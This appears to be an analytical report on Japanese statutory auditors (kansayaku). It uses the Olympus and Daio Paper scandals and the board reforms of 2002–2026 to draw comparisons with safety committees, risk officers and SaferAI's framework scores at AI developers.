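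In 2014 legislators relaxed the definition to let former employees qualify again if they had been away for ten years. They also tightened it to exclude people who worked for a parent company and close relatives of directors and key employees. Until then a parent company could send one of its own managers to sit as an outsider. Goto explains the older reasoning for outside directors, whom the law defined similarly. A person under management's influence cannot monitor it, but a parent company influences the management, not the other way round. However, a parent company may want something that is bad for the subsidiary's other shareholders.

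An "outside" kansayaku can still have business ties to the company. Among outside kansayaku at listed companies in 2025, 7.6% worked or had worked for one of the company's banks, 6.3% for a major shareholder and 5.7% for a customer, supplier or other business partner. The Tokyo Stock Exchange has a stricter category, "independent", which excludes people with links to major business partners.

The reforms have nevertheless changed the membership of kansayaku boards. The average listed company in the 2025 survey had 3.5 kansayaku, of whom about 2.5 were outsiders. Outsiders made up only a third of the auditors in Watanabe and Sakawa's sample from the early 1990s. The full-time post has changed less. Listed companies had an average of 1.01 full-time insiders and 0.36 full-time outsiders, so insiders still held about three-quarters of the full-time positions. The part-time outsiders can outvote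 the full-time insiders, but probably depend on them for much of what they know about the company.

### Staff

Kansayaku would depend less on their full-time colleagues if they had their own staff, but only 46% of the listed companies in the 2025 survey provided any. Those companies provided about two staff members on average, and more than half provided just one. At 58% of them, every staff member also had another job in the company, so only about one listed company in five had anyone who worked solely for the kansayaku.

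Companies with other board structures provide more support. Among listed companies, the association found staff at 60% of those with an audit and supervisory committee and 97% of those with three separate board committees. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the last group has only 33 companies, nearly all of them in the exchange's top section. But it suggests that companies could afford to give kansayaku more help if they wanted to.

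In 2011, the camera maker Olympus admitted that it had hidden investment losses for years. An outside committee then recommended ways to prevent a repetition, including strengthening the kansayaku's office, which had only one dedicated employee. The committee presented this step as a way to keep kansayaku independent, and the association's 2012 survey of kansayaku staff quotes the recommendation.

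Employees who divide their time between the kansayaku and another department still report to a manager there, who may well decide their pay and promotion. Staff who work only for the kansayaku are better protected while the assignment lasts. A Ministry of Justice ordinance requires a large company's board of directors to decide how employees who assist the kansayaku will be independent of the directors, but leaves the details to the company.

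The annual survey does not follow these employees' later careers, so it cannot show how many return to ordinary departments. Under lifetime employment, many probably do. The association's 2021 survey of kansayaku staff suggests that section and department heads may do most of the important work, and people at that level often have years left in their careers. An employee who helps investigate an executive today may need that executive's approval for a promotion in three years. Kansayaku can avoid this problem by hiring outside lawyers or accountants at the company's expense, but an outsider will not know which files to ask for.

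## Have kansayaku stopped misconduct?

Olympus, the camera maker whose kansayaku shared one dedicated employee, provides the most detailed record of how kansayaku behave under pressure. Its finance staff hid huge investment losses for more than ten years. Two kansayaku knew about them, and others received repeated warnings about the deals that eventually covered the losses. In January 2012 Olympus published a report by three outside lawyers on what each kansayaku had known and done. The lawyers interviewed people involved, but they had about six weeks, relied mainly on the findings of two earlier committees, and could not obtain most of the audit firms' internal papers.

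### How the losses disappeared

Like many Japanese manufacturers, Olympus turned to financial speculation after 1985, when a strong yen cut its profits. It lost money when the asset bubble burst, tried to win it back with riskier investments, and lost more. By about 1998 its investments were worth some 95 billion yen less than its books showed. New accounting rules were about to require companies to value such investments at market prices, which would have exposed the loss.

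Employees led by Hideo Yamada and Hisashi Mori arranged for Olympus to sell the investments, at roughly their original cost, to funds outside its accounts. If an investment that had cost 100 was now worth 20, a fund would buy it for 100 and Olympus would show no loss. The funds had no money of their own, so Olympus secretly financed them, either by pledging bank deposits as security for loans or by investing in other funds that passed the money on. According to Olympus' notice of December 2011, the transfers moved 117.7 billion yen of losses off its books.

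The funds still had to repay what they had borrowed, so Olympus began to overpay for acquisitions. If it paid 100 for a business worth 20, the extra 80 could go back through the funds to repay their debts. Olympus recorded the 80 as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets acquired. It could then write off the goodwill over several years, as if it were an ordinary cost of expansion.

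Olympus used two sets of deals for this. In the first, it spent 71.6 billion yen on three small Japanese companies: one that treated medical waste, one that sold health foods and one that made containers for microwave cooking. In March 2006 an Olympus investment fund paid 287 times as much per share for the health food company as it had eight months earlier. In the second, Olympus took over Gyrus, a British maker of medical equipment. It gave its financial adviser share rights as part of the fee, and later bought them back for 670 million dollars.

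### Two kansayaku who already knew

Ota, Olympus's head of accounting from 1990 to 2001, learned of the hidden losses in that job and then served as a full-time kansayaku for three years. According to Miyamoto (2013), in *オリンパス事件からみる企業統治のあり方* ("corporate governance as seen from the Olympus case"), Ota accepted the post on condition of having nothing to do with the scheme to hide the losses. The finance staff kept sending Ota written reports about the scheme and invitations to meetings, which Ota did not attend.

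Yamada, who had helped build the scheme, was a director from 2003 to June 2011. He then became a kansayaku, joining the board responsible for investigating the directors who maintained the scheme.

Miyamoto reports that the full-time and outside kansayaku at Olympus all owed their nomination to the representative director at the time. One of the outsiders had gone to high school with a representative director, and another came from a parts supplier. Ota and Yamada were the only kansayaku appointed since 2000 with expertise in finance or accounting. They were the only ones equipped to understand the scheme, and they were concealing it. This weakens the argument, often made by companies, that insiders should be chosen because they understand the business.

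### What the other kansayaku heard

Nine other kansayaku served while the losses were off the books. They attended meetings, read the main management papers and questioned directors and the audit firm. The lawyers accepted that these nine could not have discovered the scheme. The audit firm, KPMG AZSA, noticed part of the scheme in 1999 and made Olympus report a loss of 16.8 billion yen, but a detailed check of similar transactions found nothing more.

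The acquisitions were much easier to question. Iida (2012), in *オリンパス事件・大王製紙事件について* ("on the Olympus and Daio Paper cases"), writes that in November 2006 KPMG AZSA told kansayaku that the prices of the three small companies rested on "dream-like" business plans. A year later it warned them again that the investment was large and risky.

In February 2008 the directors of Olympus approved spending up to 61.4 billion yen on more shares in the three companies. This was more than Olympus' net profit for the year to March 2007. The proposal included a range of prices and a note that an outside valuation was on order. None of the four kansayaku, two insiders and two outsiders, objected.

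At their own meeting afterwards, the kansayaku said that the company had made earlier deals without analysing them, and doubted whether the directors could judge businesses so different from Olympus's own. They also thought management seemed not to be disclosing the risks. They were right on all three points. Olympus did not complete the purchase for another month, and under the individual-exercise rule any one of the four could have demanded the valuation or called for another board meeting. None did, and the lawyers found no sign that any of them read the valuation when it arrived.

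The fees for Gyrus should have worried the kansayaku more. In November 2007 the board had approved a fee of about 11 billion yen. By May 2008, KPMG AZSA's audit summary put it at about 19 billion, an increase that required another board vote under the company's rules. The kansayaku did not object. Nor did they object in September, when the board replaced some of the adviser's share rights with preferred shares worth about twice as much. In November the board agreed to buy back those shares for at least 530 million dollars, three times their issue value.

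KPMG AZSA took its concerns to the kansayaku in December 2008, and in April 2009 it put them in writing and urged the kansayaku to use their powers. In May the kansayaku hired a lawyer, an accountant and a professor to investigate. After eight days, this panel reported that it had found no breach of duty by the directors, but it gave no opinion on what the preferred shares were worth. The kansayaku adopted its conclusion the same day. The next day KPMG AZSA told the panel several things it had not known, including that the valuation of the three small companies was done without examining their business plans. Neither the panel nor the kansayaku reopened the matter.

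KPMG AZSA approved the accounts two days later, and the day after that the president told the firm that Olympus would not renew its contract. Appointing a new firm required the kansayaku board's consent, so the kansayaku had a say in replacing the auditors who had been warning them. In March 2010, with Ernst & Young ShinNihon auditing the accounts, the directors approved paying 620 million dollars for the preferred shares. Three kansayaku attended and raised no objection, and the fourth had agreed the day before.

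Before it left, KPMG AZSA made Olympus write down the three small companies by 55.7 billion yen. It also withheld its final audit report until the board cancelled the first decision to buy back the preferred shares. It had this leverage because management needed its signature, and the kansayaku could have used their own annual report in the same way.

The lawyers excused KPMG AZSA partly because the kansayaku and their panel had found nothing illegal. They also excused the kansayaku for not noticing that the balance sheets were wrong, because the audit firms had approved them. Either excuse is reasonable on its own, but together they allowed two sets of overseers to rely on each other. An AI developer could have the same problem if its safety committee and an outside evaluator each trusted the other's approval.

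### The president who asked questions

The small magazine Facta published an article on the acquisitions in the summer of 2011. Michael Woodford, a Briton who had worked at Olympus for thirty years and had just become president, hired accountants to examine the Gyrus fees and then demanded that the whole board resign. On October 14, the board dismissed him as president in a meeting that lasted minutes (Aronson 2012, *The Olympus Scandal and Corporate Governance Reform*).

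Yamada, by then a kansayaku, had criticised Woodford to the other kansayaku and steered them towards supporting the dismissal. The three who did not know about the losses said nothing at the meeting. They later explained that they doubted Woodford's fitness as president and expected management to deal with the allegations separately. The lawyers accepted this explanation, noting that Woodford would remain a director. This seems generous, since the board was removing the one executive pressing for an investigation and leaving the matter to the people Woodford had accused.

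Woodford took the story to the Financial Times, and Olympus' shares eventually lost nearly 80% of their value. A journalist and the company's president exposed the scheme without any help from the kansayaku.

### What the lawyers and courts decided

The lawyers concluded that Ota had breached a kansayaku's duty of care by keeping quiet, and put the resulting loss at 3.73 billion yen. They held the four kansayaku of 2008 jointly responsible for another 4.66 billion yen for failing to challenge the acquisitions. Yamada had breached the duty too, but the lawyers left that claim to a separate committee examining the directors.

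Olympus then filed two lawsuits, each on the last day of the sixty-day period. On November 9, 2011, a shareholder demanded that the company sue the directors responsible. The kansayaku had to decide, and their board appointed a committee of lawyers to advise it. Olympus sued 19 current and former directors on January 8, 2012. A shareholder had made a similar demand about the kansayaku on November 18. That demand went to the directors, who sued the five kansayaku on the company's behalf on January 17, for 500 million yen each. Some of the people responsible for bringing one suit were defendants in the other.

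In the case against the directors, the kansayaku used their most drastic power. Olympus' *Notice Concerning Judgment for Damages against Former Directors of the Company* (2017) states that 13 directors who had not taken part in the fraud settled in 2016. The Tokyo District Court held the other six liable in April 2017. It ordered Yamada, Mori and the former president Tsuyoshi Kikukawa to pay up to 58.8 billion yen between them. An appeal court later cleared some of the six. Its judgment, which the Courts of Japan publish without names, orders two defendants to pay about 58.7 billion yen jointly and makes a third defendant share liability for a further 620 million yen.

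Few individuals could pay such sums, but the kansayaku gave the company a way to pursue its former leaders. They did so only after the fraud was public and a shareholder had triggered a deadline for them to act.

The penalties for the company were much smaller. The Financial Services Agency ordered it to pay 191.8 million yen, and the Tokyo Stock Exchange fined it 10 million yen, the maximum. Aronson records that three former executives and the company also pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

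### A chairman's gambling debts

The kansayaku at Daio Paper seem to have known nothing about the loans its chairman took from group companies. Between May 2010 and September 2011 the chairman, a member of the founding Ikawa family, borrowed 10.7 billion yen from seven of these companies and spent it in casinos. Ikawa would telephone a subsidiary's officers, tell them to transfer the money by the next day, and order them to keep quiet. The officers drew up the loan contracts afterwards. By the end, about 4.5 billion yen was probably unrecoverable.

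Iida attributes the kansayaku's silence to poor contact with the accounting department, and observes that they could not act without information. But the company had the information. The director in charge of accounting learned of the loans in July 2010 from the subsidiaries' quarterly figures, but assumed the loans were for the business. The annual securities report for the year to March 2011 disclosed 2.35 billion yen in loans to Ikawa. When the board discussed that report, the directors received only the parts that had changed because of new rules, and they did not notice the loans.

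Employees had a hotline for reporting misconduct, but it went to a manager in the legal and publicity department, and any report would soon have reached Ikawa. One subsidiary avoided the hotline and exposed the loans by telling the department in charge of affiliated companies. A hotline to the kansayaku might have exposed them earlier. Still, the kansayaku's ignorance is only a partial excuse, because a loan to the chairman is an obvious thing for them to ask about.

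### An objection at Ebara

Much less is recorded about kansayaku who resisted. In 2008 an officer of the pump maker Ebara refused to approve the annual accounts. Miyamoto describes this person as an outside director, but cites a newspaper article whose headline refers to a kansayaku who speaks up. The accounts then had to go to a shareholders' vote, which also suggests that the officer was a kansayaku. In a company with an accounting auditor, the directors can normally finalise the accounts themselves and only report them to shareholders, but they lose this power if even one kansayaku formally rejects the auditor's work.

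This took a decision away from the directors and forced them to defend the accounts in public, and a single kansayaku could do it without going to court or persuading any colleague. It did not prove that the accounts were wrong or stop anyone from doing anything.

There appears to be no published count of the lawsuits or injunction requests that kansayaku have brought. Miyamoto wrote in 2013 that kansayaku had recently used their powers in a small number of cases, and connected this with lawsuits holding them liable for doing nothing. A low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that directors back down when kansayaku might sue or that directors know kansayaku won't. The directors of Olympus, at least, showed no sign of being deterred by the possibility of a suit.

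### Not knowing and not acting

These cases involve two kinds of failure, which call for different remedies. Kansayaku who do not know about misconduct need better information, more staff or more expertise. Those who know enough to be suspicious and still do nothing need more independence or more courage.

| Episode | What the kansayaku knew | What they did | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympus: hidden losses, Ota and Yamada | That the company was hiding them | Kept quiet | To act |
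| Olympus: hidden losses, other kansayaku | Nothing | Carried out normal audits | To learn |
| Olympus: three small companies, 2008 | The audit firm's warnings | Shared their doubts with each other | To act |
| Olympus: Gyrus fees, 2008–2010 | Fees far above the approved amount | Commissioned a quick review, then let the payment through | To act |
| Olympus: Woodford's dismissal, 2011 | Woodford's allegations | Raised no objection | To act |
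| Daio Paper: loans, 2010–2011 | Apparently nothing | Nothing | To learn |
| Ebara: accounts, 2008 | Enough to object | Refused approval | None |

The two failures overlap. Four of the Olympus kansayaku never learned why the company was overpaying, but they might have if they had insisted on a proper valuation. The table also relies partly on hindsight, because an overpriced acquisition may simply be a bad one. Even so, the more serious failures at Olympus came after the kansayaku had been warned. Fuller access to test results would help an AI developer's safety committee with the first kind of failure, but it would do little if members privately agreed that a release looked rushed and still let it go ahead.

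### What a list of scandals can prove

Kansayaku will have failed in almost every scandal, however good they are at preventing them, because a scandal is misconduct that nobody stopped in time. If a kansayaku talks a director out of a fraud, no investigation follows and no newspaper reports it.

The number of public scandals cannot show how often kansayaku prevent fraud, because nobody knows how many executives were tempted to commit it. Suppose that executives at 100 companies consider a fraud, and that half of the frauds they carry out eventually become public. The public will learn of 10 scandals if kansayaku prevent 80 of the frauds, and 50 if they prevent none. In both cases, the kansayaku failed in every scandal that anyone can study.

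The same problem hides failures as well as successes. Olympus might have kept its scheme secret if Facta had not published the story or a more compliant president had been in charge. Kansayaku at other companies may have missed misconduct that is still not public.

So the cases cannot show how often kansayaku fail, but they are useful for testing particular claims about the office. Olympus disproves the claim that strong legal powers are enough, since its kansayaku had all of them and a month to question the 2008 purchase. It also casts doubt on the idea that fear of personal liability will make kansayaku speak up. Iida suggests that the Olympus kansayaku either never imagined a lawsuit or thought it too unlikely to worry about.

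### Defenders and critics

After the Olympus scandal, Japanese business leaders argued against generalizing from it. Aronson quotes an official of the Japan Association of Corporate Executives who warned against strict regulation based on "a few bad apples". Keidanren, the main business federation, had earlier stressed the independence of kansayaku and argued that companies should decide for themselves whether to have outside directors. It described the board and the kansayaku as two separate structures for monitoring management.

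A stronger defence is that kansayaku do their most useful work informally, before proposals reach the board. A full-time kansayaku is in the building every day, reads proposals early, and knows whom to ask about them. An executive who hears a quiet objection at that stage can change a contract without losing face, and may be more willing to do so than after a public row. This is plausible, and such changes may well be common for small breaches of the rules. But nobody records these conversations, so the defence is very hard to test.

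The Olympus case supports the idea that kansayaku can catch problems early, but not that they can correct them quietly. They spotted most of what was wrong with the 2008 purchase on the day the board approved it, but discussed their doubts only with each other. The finance department also deliberately deceived them, despite their daily presence at the company.

Critics point out that kansayaku have no vote, and Aronson mentions a German commentator who called the arrangement a "one and a half tier board". But a vote would probably have made little difference at Olympus, where a group of senior executives settled matters in advance and the chair pushed decisions through the board without a clear vote. Three of the fifteen directors were outsiders with full voting rights, and they did not object either. Toshiba had replaced its kansayaku with committees of voting directors before its own accounting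 scandal in 2015.

The critics' complaint about dependence on management fits the evidence better. In a 2012 survey that Miyamoto cites, at 89% of listed companies management chose the candidates and the kansayaku merely consented. Miyamoto doubts that different powers would have helped at Olympus while the representative director still picked the people who would use them. Most companies choose their kansayaku in much the same way and do not hide enormous losses, so dependence cannot be the whole explanation. But it helps explain why nobody at Olympus was inclined to press a colleague for an answer.

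A habit of consensus also discouraged objections. One participant in the decision on the three small companies recalled going along with it because Mori, a colleague, was so insistent. Iida describes a trap in which several people think a proposal is wrong and would oppose it if they knew that others would join them. Each fears retaliation for objecting alone, so they all stay silent, and each concludes from the others' silence that nobody shares their doubts. The individual-exercise rule legally allows a kansayaku to act without allies, but it doesn't remove the fear of objecting alone.

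Iida therefore suggests rewarding overseers who speak up as well as punishing those who do not, and putting more outsiders on the board of directors. The outsiders might help simply by giving a kansayaku who is considering an objection reason to expect support, even if they never uncover a fraud themselves. The three outside directors at Olympus gave no support, so Iida adds that the law may also need a stricter test of who counts as an outsider.

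## Why did Japan add other structures, and what have companies chosen?

Japanese policy already favored putting more outsiders on the board of directors, as Iida recommends, when the Olympus scandal broke. Since the 2002 reform, companies have been able to replace their kansayaku with committees of directors, who can vote on the board, and in 2014 legislators added an easier version of this option. Goto points out that work on the 2014 reform began twenty months before the scandal, and that the scandal had little effect on the reform. The reformers were mainly concerned with judging whether a chief executive is any good, which kansayaku were never meant to do.

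### A board that can replace the chief executive

The idea came from the United States, where the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg argued in 1976 that the only workable job for a board of directors was to monitor the managers, and that its members had to be independent of them to do it. Spiegel explains in *Independent Directors in Japan* that executives had long run American companies, so Eisenberg was giving boards a new purpose. Under this monitoring model, the board leaves most business decisions to the executives, judges the results, and replaces the chief executive if the results are poor. By 2017, 85% of American directors met the legal test of independence.

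Japanese boards made many business decisions themselves and left the checking to the kansayaku. In January 2012 the Japan Audit & Supervisory Board Members Association acknowledged that this failure to separate management from oversight had become the main criticism of Japanese companies when compared with American ones. Foreign institutions also complained that the companies were too inward-looking.

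In *企業統治の在り方に関する論点の検討(1)* ("examination of issues in corporate governance"), a paper for the 2014 reform, Japan's Ministry of Justice considered giving kansayaku a vote on appointing and removing the representative director. It concluded that such a vote would contradict the nature of the office, because kansayaku are specialist auditors who are separate from the body that makes business decisions. Overseers with a vote would therefore have to be directors.

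The reformers also wanted companies to take more risks. Spiegel writes that earlier amendments were meant to keep managers within the law, while those since the late 1990s have mainly been meant to improve managers' performance. Japan's Corporate Governance Code, a set of principles that listed companies must follow or explain why they do not, has had the same priority since 2015. An AI developer thinking of copying the reforms would need to consider that Japan adopted the monitoring model partly to make executives bolder, whereas a safety body often has to slow them down.

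### Committees of voting directors

A company with the 2002 structure has no kansayaku. Its board appoints executive officers to run the business and can delegate most decisions to them. Three committees oversee them, each with at least three directors and a majority of outsiders. The nomination committee chooses the company's nominees for director, the remuneration committee sets the pay of each director and executive officer, and the audit committee takes over the work of the kansayaku. The board cannot overrule the nomination or remuneration committee. This rule was meant to compensate for the fact that insiders would probably still hold most board seats.

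However, the full board, not the nomination committee, appoints and dismisses the chief executive and other executive officers, so an insider majority can keep a chief executive whom every outsider wants to remove. The outsiders' best response might be to leave some of those insiders off the list of board candidates at the next annual election.

The 2014 structure has a single audit and supervisory committee of at least three directors, most of them outsiders. The Ministry of Justice's *Handling of Commercial and Corporation Registration Affairs* (2015) describes protections for its members that resemble those of kansayaku. Shareholders elect them separately from the other directors, for two-year terms rather than one-year terms, and can remove them only by a special resolution. The committee can also give a shareholders' meeting its opinion on the other directors' election and pay, so its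 members can oppose management in public.

| | Kansayaku board | Audit and supervisory committee (2014) | Audit committee of a three-committee company (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the board of directors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who picks the members | Shareholders | Shareholders | The board, from among the directors |
| Outsiders | At least half | Majority | Majority |
| Remit | Legality | Legality and appropriateness | Legality and appropriateness |
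| Full-time member | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Power to investigate | Each member alone | As the committee decides | As the committee decides |
| Term | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |

Many companies with the 2014 structure have a full-time member anyway, including 85% of the 688 companies in a 2016 study that Goto cites. The loss of each member's individual power to investigate is harder to make up for. Goto explains that legislators thought this power unnecessary because outsiders hold the majority on these committees, so management is less likely to control their decisions. But an outside majority helps only if the outsiders are willing to act. At Olympus, neither the outside kansayaku nor the outside directors were willing, and a committee of people like them could stop a braver member from investigating.

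### What companies have chosen

In July 2026, for the first time, fewer than half of the companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange had a kansayaku board. The figures come from the exchange's *Appointment of Independent Directors / Establishment of Nomination and Remuneration Committees* (2026). The Prime Market is the exchange's top section, and the JPX-Nikkei 400 is an index of leading companies.

| Group (number of companies) | Kansayaku board | Audit and supervisory committee | Three committees |
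|---|---|---|---|
| All listed companies (3,708) | 49.7% | 47.6% | 2.7% |
| Prime Market (1,551) | 44.1% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Standard Market (1,563) | 52.2% | 46.9% | 0.9% |
| Growth Market (594) | 57.7% | 41.6% | 0.7% |
| JPX-Nikkei 400 (394) | 47.5% | 41.6% | 10.9% |

The 2014 structure has spread quickly. Companies could first adopt it in May 2015, and by January 2017, 19.5% of listed companies had done so. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of companies with a kansayaku board fell by 157, to 1,843. Not all of this drop came from companies switching structures, because the exchange also had 93 fewer companies in total. The kansayaku board is still the most common choice among the leading companies in the JPX-Nikkei 400.

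### Why so few companies have three committees

Goto repeats the usual explanation for the 2002 structure's unpopularity, which is that companies did not want outsiders to control nominations and pay. Shareholders were not the obstacle. *指名委員会等設置会社の見直しによる企業への影響* ("effects on companies of revising the three-committee structure"; Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026) looked at 28 companies that had switched to three committees since 2015. On average, 97% of the votes cast favoured the change, and the lowest figure was 90.9%. A few companies have switched to repair their reputations, including the bank Mizuho, which did so after criticism of its loans to crime organisations.

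Companies also make the more respectable objection that the structure gives a few directors too much power. The Japan Association of Corporate Directors told the panel now reviewing the Companies Act that some members of nomination committees had used their influence over top appointments to protect their own positions, and that some had rewritten the committee's internal rules to stay on after their choice of executives turned out badly. It also described cases in which most of the board thought a candidate unsuitable but could not take the name off the company's list. An AI developer that let a small safety body choose its own members could have the same trouble.

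Companies have been much more willing to accept outsiders' advice. In 2026, 87.2% of Prime Market companies had a voluntary nomination committee, compared with 7.8% of companies in the exchange's top section in 2015. Outside directors are the majority on 95% of these committees. The board can usually ignore or abolish such a committee, but the committee's advice may still influence decisions. Goto mentions the retailer Seven & i, whose leader, Suzuki, resigned in 2016 after failing to remove the president of a subsidiary.

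### Better overseers, or fewer of them?

The 2014 structure did not change who decided nominations and pay. It also meant that companies needed fewer outsiders, which mattered because every listed company would soon be expected under the Governance Code to have at least two independent directors. A company with a kansayaku board already needed two outside kansayaku, and they would not count toward that number because they are not directors.

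Companies still need fewer outsiders with an audit and supervisory committee than with a kansayaku board, even as the Code has become more demanding. The Code now calls for at least a third of a Prime Market company's directors to be independent, so a company with nine directors, about the average, needs three. If it has a kansayaku board, it also needs at least two outside kansayaku, making five outsiders in all. Three are enough with an audit and supervisory committee, because two of them can also sit on the committee.

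Legislators added other incentives. The board can delegate major decisions to individual directors if most of its members are outsiders or if the articles of incorporation allow it. If the committee approves a transaction between the company and one of its directors, the law no longer presumes that a director was at fault when the company loses money on it.

Companies may have shifted because they concluded that overseers do better work when they can vote, or because they found a cheaper way to comply with the rules. The Daiwa Institute's figures initially seem to support the first explanation. Outsiders are a majority of the directors at 30% of companies with an audit and supervisory committee, but at only 13% of those with a kansayaku board.

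Some of that difference comes from appointing existing outside kansayaku as directors. Suppose a company has three outsiders among its nine directors and appoints its two outside kansayaku to the board. The outsiders' share of the board rises from 33% to 45%, although nobody new has joined the company. Many companies did something similar. Among those that switched by April 2016, 70% of the outside directors on the new committees had been outside kansayaku. Some investors complained that the total number of outsiders had not increased, but Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, decided not to oppose the practice for the time being.

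Switching from kansayaku to an audit and supervisory committee seems to have changed little about who chairs the board. The president does at 83% of companies with the committee and 82% of those with kansayaku. The figure is only 29% at companies with three committees, 84% of which have a majority of outsiders on the board.

Convenience therefore explains the popularity of the 2014 structure, at least in its early years, better than any discovery that overseers work better with a vote. Companies' choices are also weak evidence about which overseers work best, because the directors who propose the structure are the people the overseers will check. A change made for convenience can still be useful, though, because a former outside kansayaku who becomes a director gains a vote on the board.

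How useful that power is depends mostly on how many other outside directors have it. Goto doubts that one or two outside directors could dismiss a failing chief executive if the insiders resisted. In 2014 independent directors were a majority at only 1.4% of companies in the exchange's top section, so they could rarely decide a vote without support from other directors. By 2026 the share was 29.9%.

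Even one outside director may improve a company's results. Goto cites a study by Takuji Saitō that found operating performance improved significantly in the three years after a company appointed its first outside director, though the study did not fully explain why. The case that outside directors help with misconduct is weaker. Japanese reformers did not expect independent directors to be better than outside kansayaku at detecting false accounts, and the scandal at Toshiba, which had three committees, was consistent with that view.

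### Voting on a decision and then auditing it

A director who votes for an acquisition and later has to investigate it is reviewing their own decision, a conflict that kansayaku avoid. The Ministry of Justice raised this problem when it proposed the 2014 structure, and its paper suggested two answers. Committee members do not run the business, so they might still be able to oversee the people who do. Voting is also a form of oversight, because a member can help defeat a bad proposal instead of only criticising it.

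The second answer is convincing when a member votes against the proposal. But a member who votes for it has a reason not to find fault with it later, and most board proposals pass. The ministry also suggested narrowing the range of matters the board must decide. This reduces the conflict, since members can audit decisions they took no part in, but it also removes their vote on those decisions.

An AI developer would also have to choose whether its overseers vote on releasing a model. A vote might let them block the release. Without one, they could investigate afterwards without having to defend a decision of their own, but the model would already be in use.

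### Changes in 2026

The Financial Services Agency and the Tokyo Stock Exchange finished revising the Governance Code on July 21, 2026. Their summary, *The Revised Corporate Governance Code to Promote Growth Investments* (2026), notes the view that a company replacing its kansayaku board with either committee structure needs a stronger internal audit function. That view makes sense because the company may be giving up its only full-time overseer, and committee members who visit once or twice a month need somebody else to do the daily checking. The revision also addresses the shortage of support for kansayaku who remain. The Financial Services Agency's *Message to Management of Listed Companies Regarding the Revised Corporate Governance Code* (2026) stresses the need for staff to support both directors and kansayaku. Companies have until July 2027 to report how they apply the revised code.

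Changes to the Companies Act will take longer. A government panel has been working on them since April 2025, and the Daiwa Institute expects a draft outline in 2027 or later. The Ministry of Justice describes the current proposals in *要綱案の取りまとめに向けた検討（３）* (2026) ("deliberations towards a draft outline"). The most prominent would let the board of a three-committee company change the nomination committee's list of candidates if most of the directors are outsiders. The company would have to tell shareholders about the change, and the committee could explain at the shareholders' meeting why it disagreed.

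Two of the other proposals would give audit committees protections that kansayaku already have. Any director of a three-committee company can currently read the audit committee's minutes, even an executive whom the committee suspects of fraud, whereas directors have no right to read a kansayaku board's minutes. The ministry proposes to bar executives from reading the audit committee's minutes, and the kansayaku association would bar every director who is not on the committee. The ministry would also let the audit committee decide whether it needs staff, as kansayaku can.

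Another proposal could weaken the power of kansayaku to sue. The ministry would let companies agree in advance to limit an executive's liability, as they already can for kansayaku, except where the executive's interests conflict with the company's. A kansayaku who sued an executive for ordinary carelessness might then recover only the agreed amount, however large the loss.

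## Which bodies oversee safety inside AI developers, and who picks their members?

Japanese law specifies which overseers a large company must have and how they are elected. AI developers have mostly designed their own oversight, so the same job may belong to an executive at one company and a group of trustees at another. Some safety bodies are part of management, and others are committees of the board of directors. Anthropic also has a trust outside the board that elects most of the directors. A body's position affects how much information its members get and whom they have to please.

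### How twelve developers scored

The broadest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025. Reviewers at the research organisation SaferAI graded each framework on 65 weighted criteria and explained all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

The median score for risk governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who can challenge them, was only 20%. But a developer that copied the best provision on each governance point from the twelve frameworks would have scored 75%. Copying would have helped much less in the more technical parts. The reviewers plausibly suggest that this is because other industries have long experience of risk committees and auditors, while methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are still new.

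| Developer | Risk governance overall | Risk committee of managers | Risk committee of the board | Internal audit | Challenge to management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 90% | 10% or less | 25% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 10% or less | 50% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less |
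| Meta | 15% | 25% | 10% or less | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% or less |

SaferAI applied a standard that it had devised itself, since two of its reviewers, Campos and Papadatos, had led the writing of the earlier framework. A company might reasonably reply that it organises the same work differently. That reply is weaker for internal audit, where seven of the twelve companies scored zero, because checks by people who did not make the decision are hard to replace.

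Some of the scores are also out of date, because Anthropic has rewritten its framework since the review. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

### Officers and committees within management

Managers see test results early and understand them better than most outsiders could. But they work for the chief executive, who can usually reassign or dismiss them.

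G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had the most clearly defined committee of managers. Its members were the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. G42 promised to give them detailed results of its capability tests at least every six months. The committee consisted of company insiders by design, and OpenAI has a similar advisory group.

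Google DeepMind described two councils in 2025. Its chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and co-founder Shane Legg led a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence. The framework that SaferAI graded referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to it. An outsider cannot tell from that wording whether these bodies advise or oversee, who appoints the members, or whether they could stop a release.

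Of the twelve developers, only Microsoft explicitly named risk owners, giving designated senior executives authority over particular risks. It also has a chief responsible AI officer, but the framework did not clearly define the job. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, although the reviewers could not tell whether its auditors examine AI risks or only check whether staff followed the procedure.

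In its framework, Meta mentioned a leadership team that takes part in decisions and said it consults outside experts "where relevant", but it gave nobody the standing job of challenging management. xAI published even less. The reviewers found its rules for deciding whether to proceed vague, and gave it zero for reporting risks to senior management and the board. However, xAI did promise to review regularly whether it was following its framework, and it was the only developer to specify what access outside reviewers would get.

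Anthropic relies more on a single person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy that SaferAI graded, the officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions and ensuring that safety work had enough resources. SaferAI could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make these decisions or challenge them. In October 2024, Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders of Anthropic. A co-founder probably has more influence over the chief executive than an ordinary employee would, but is also judging a company they helped build.

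Employees could report breaches of the policy to this officer anonymously, and a complaint about the officer could go to the board instead. Anthropic now has a separate policy on such reports and on retaliation. The company also reviews models before its own staff start using them, a process its *Risk Report* (2026) covers. That review matters because outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists.

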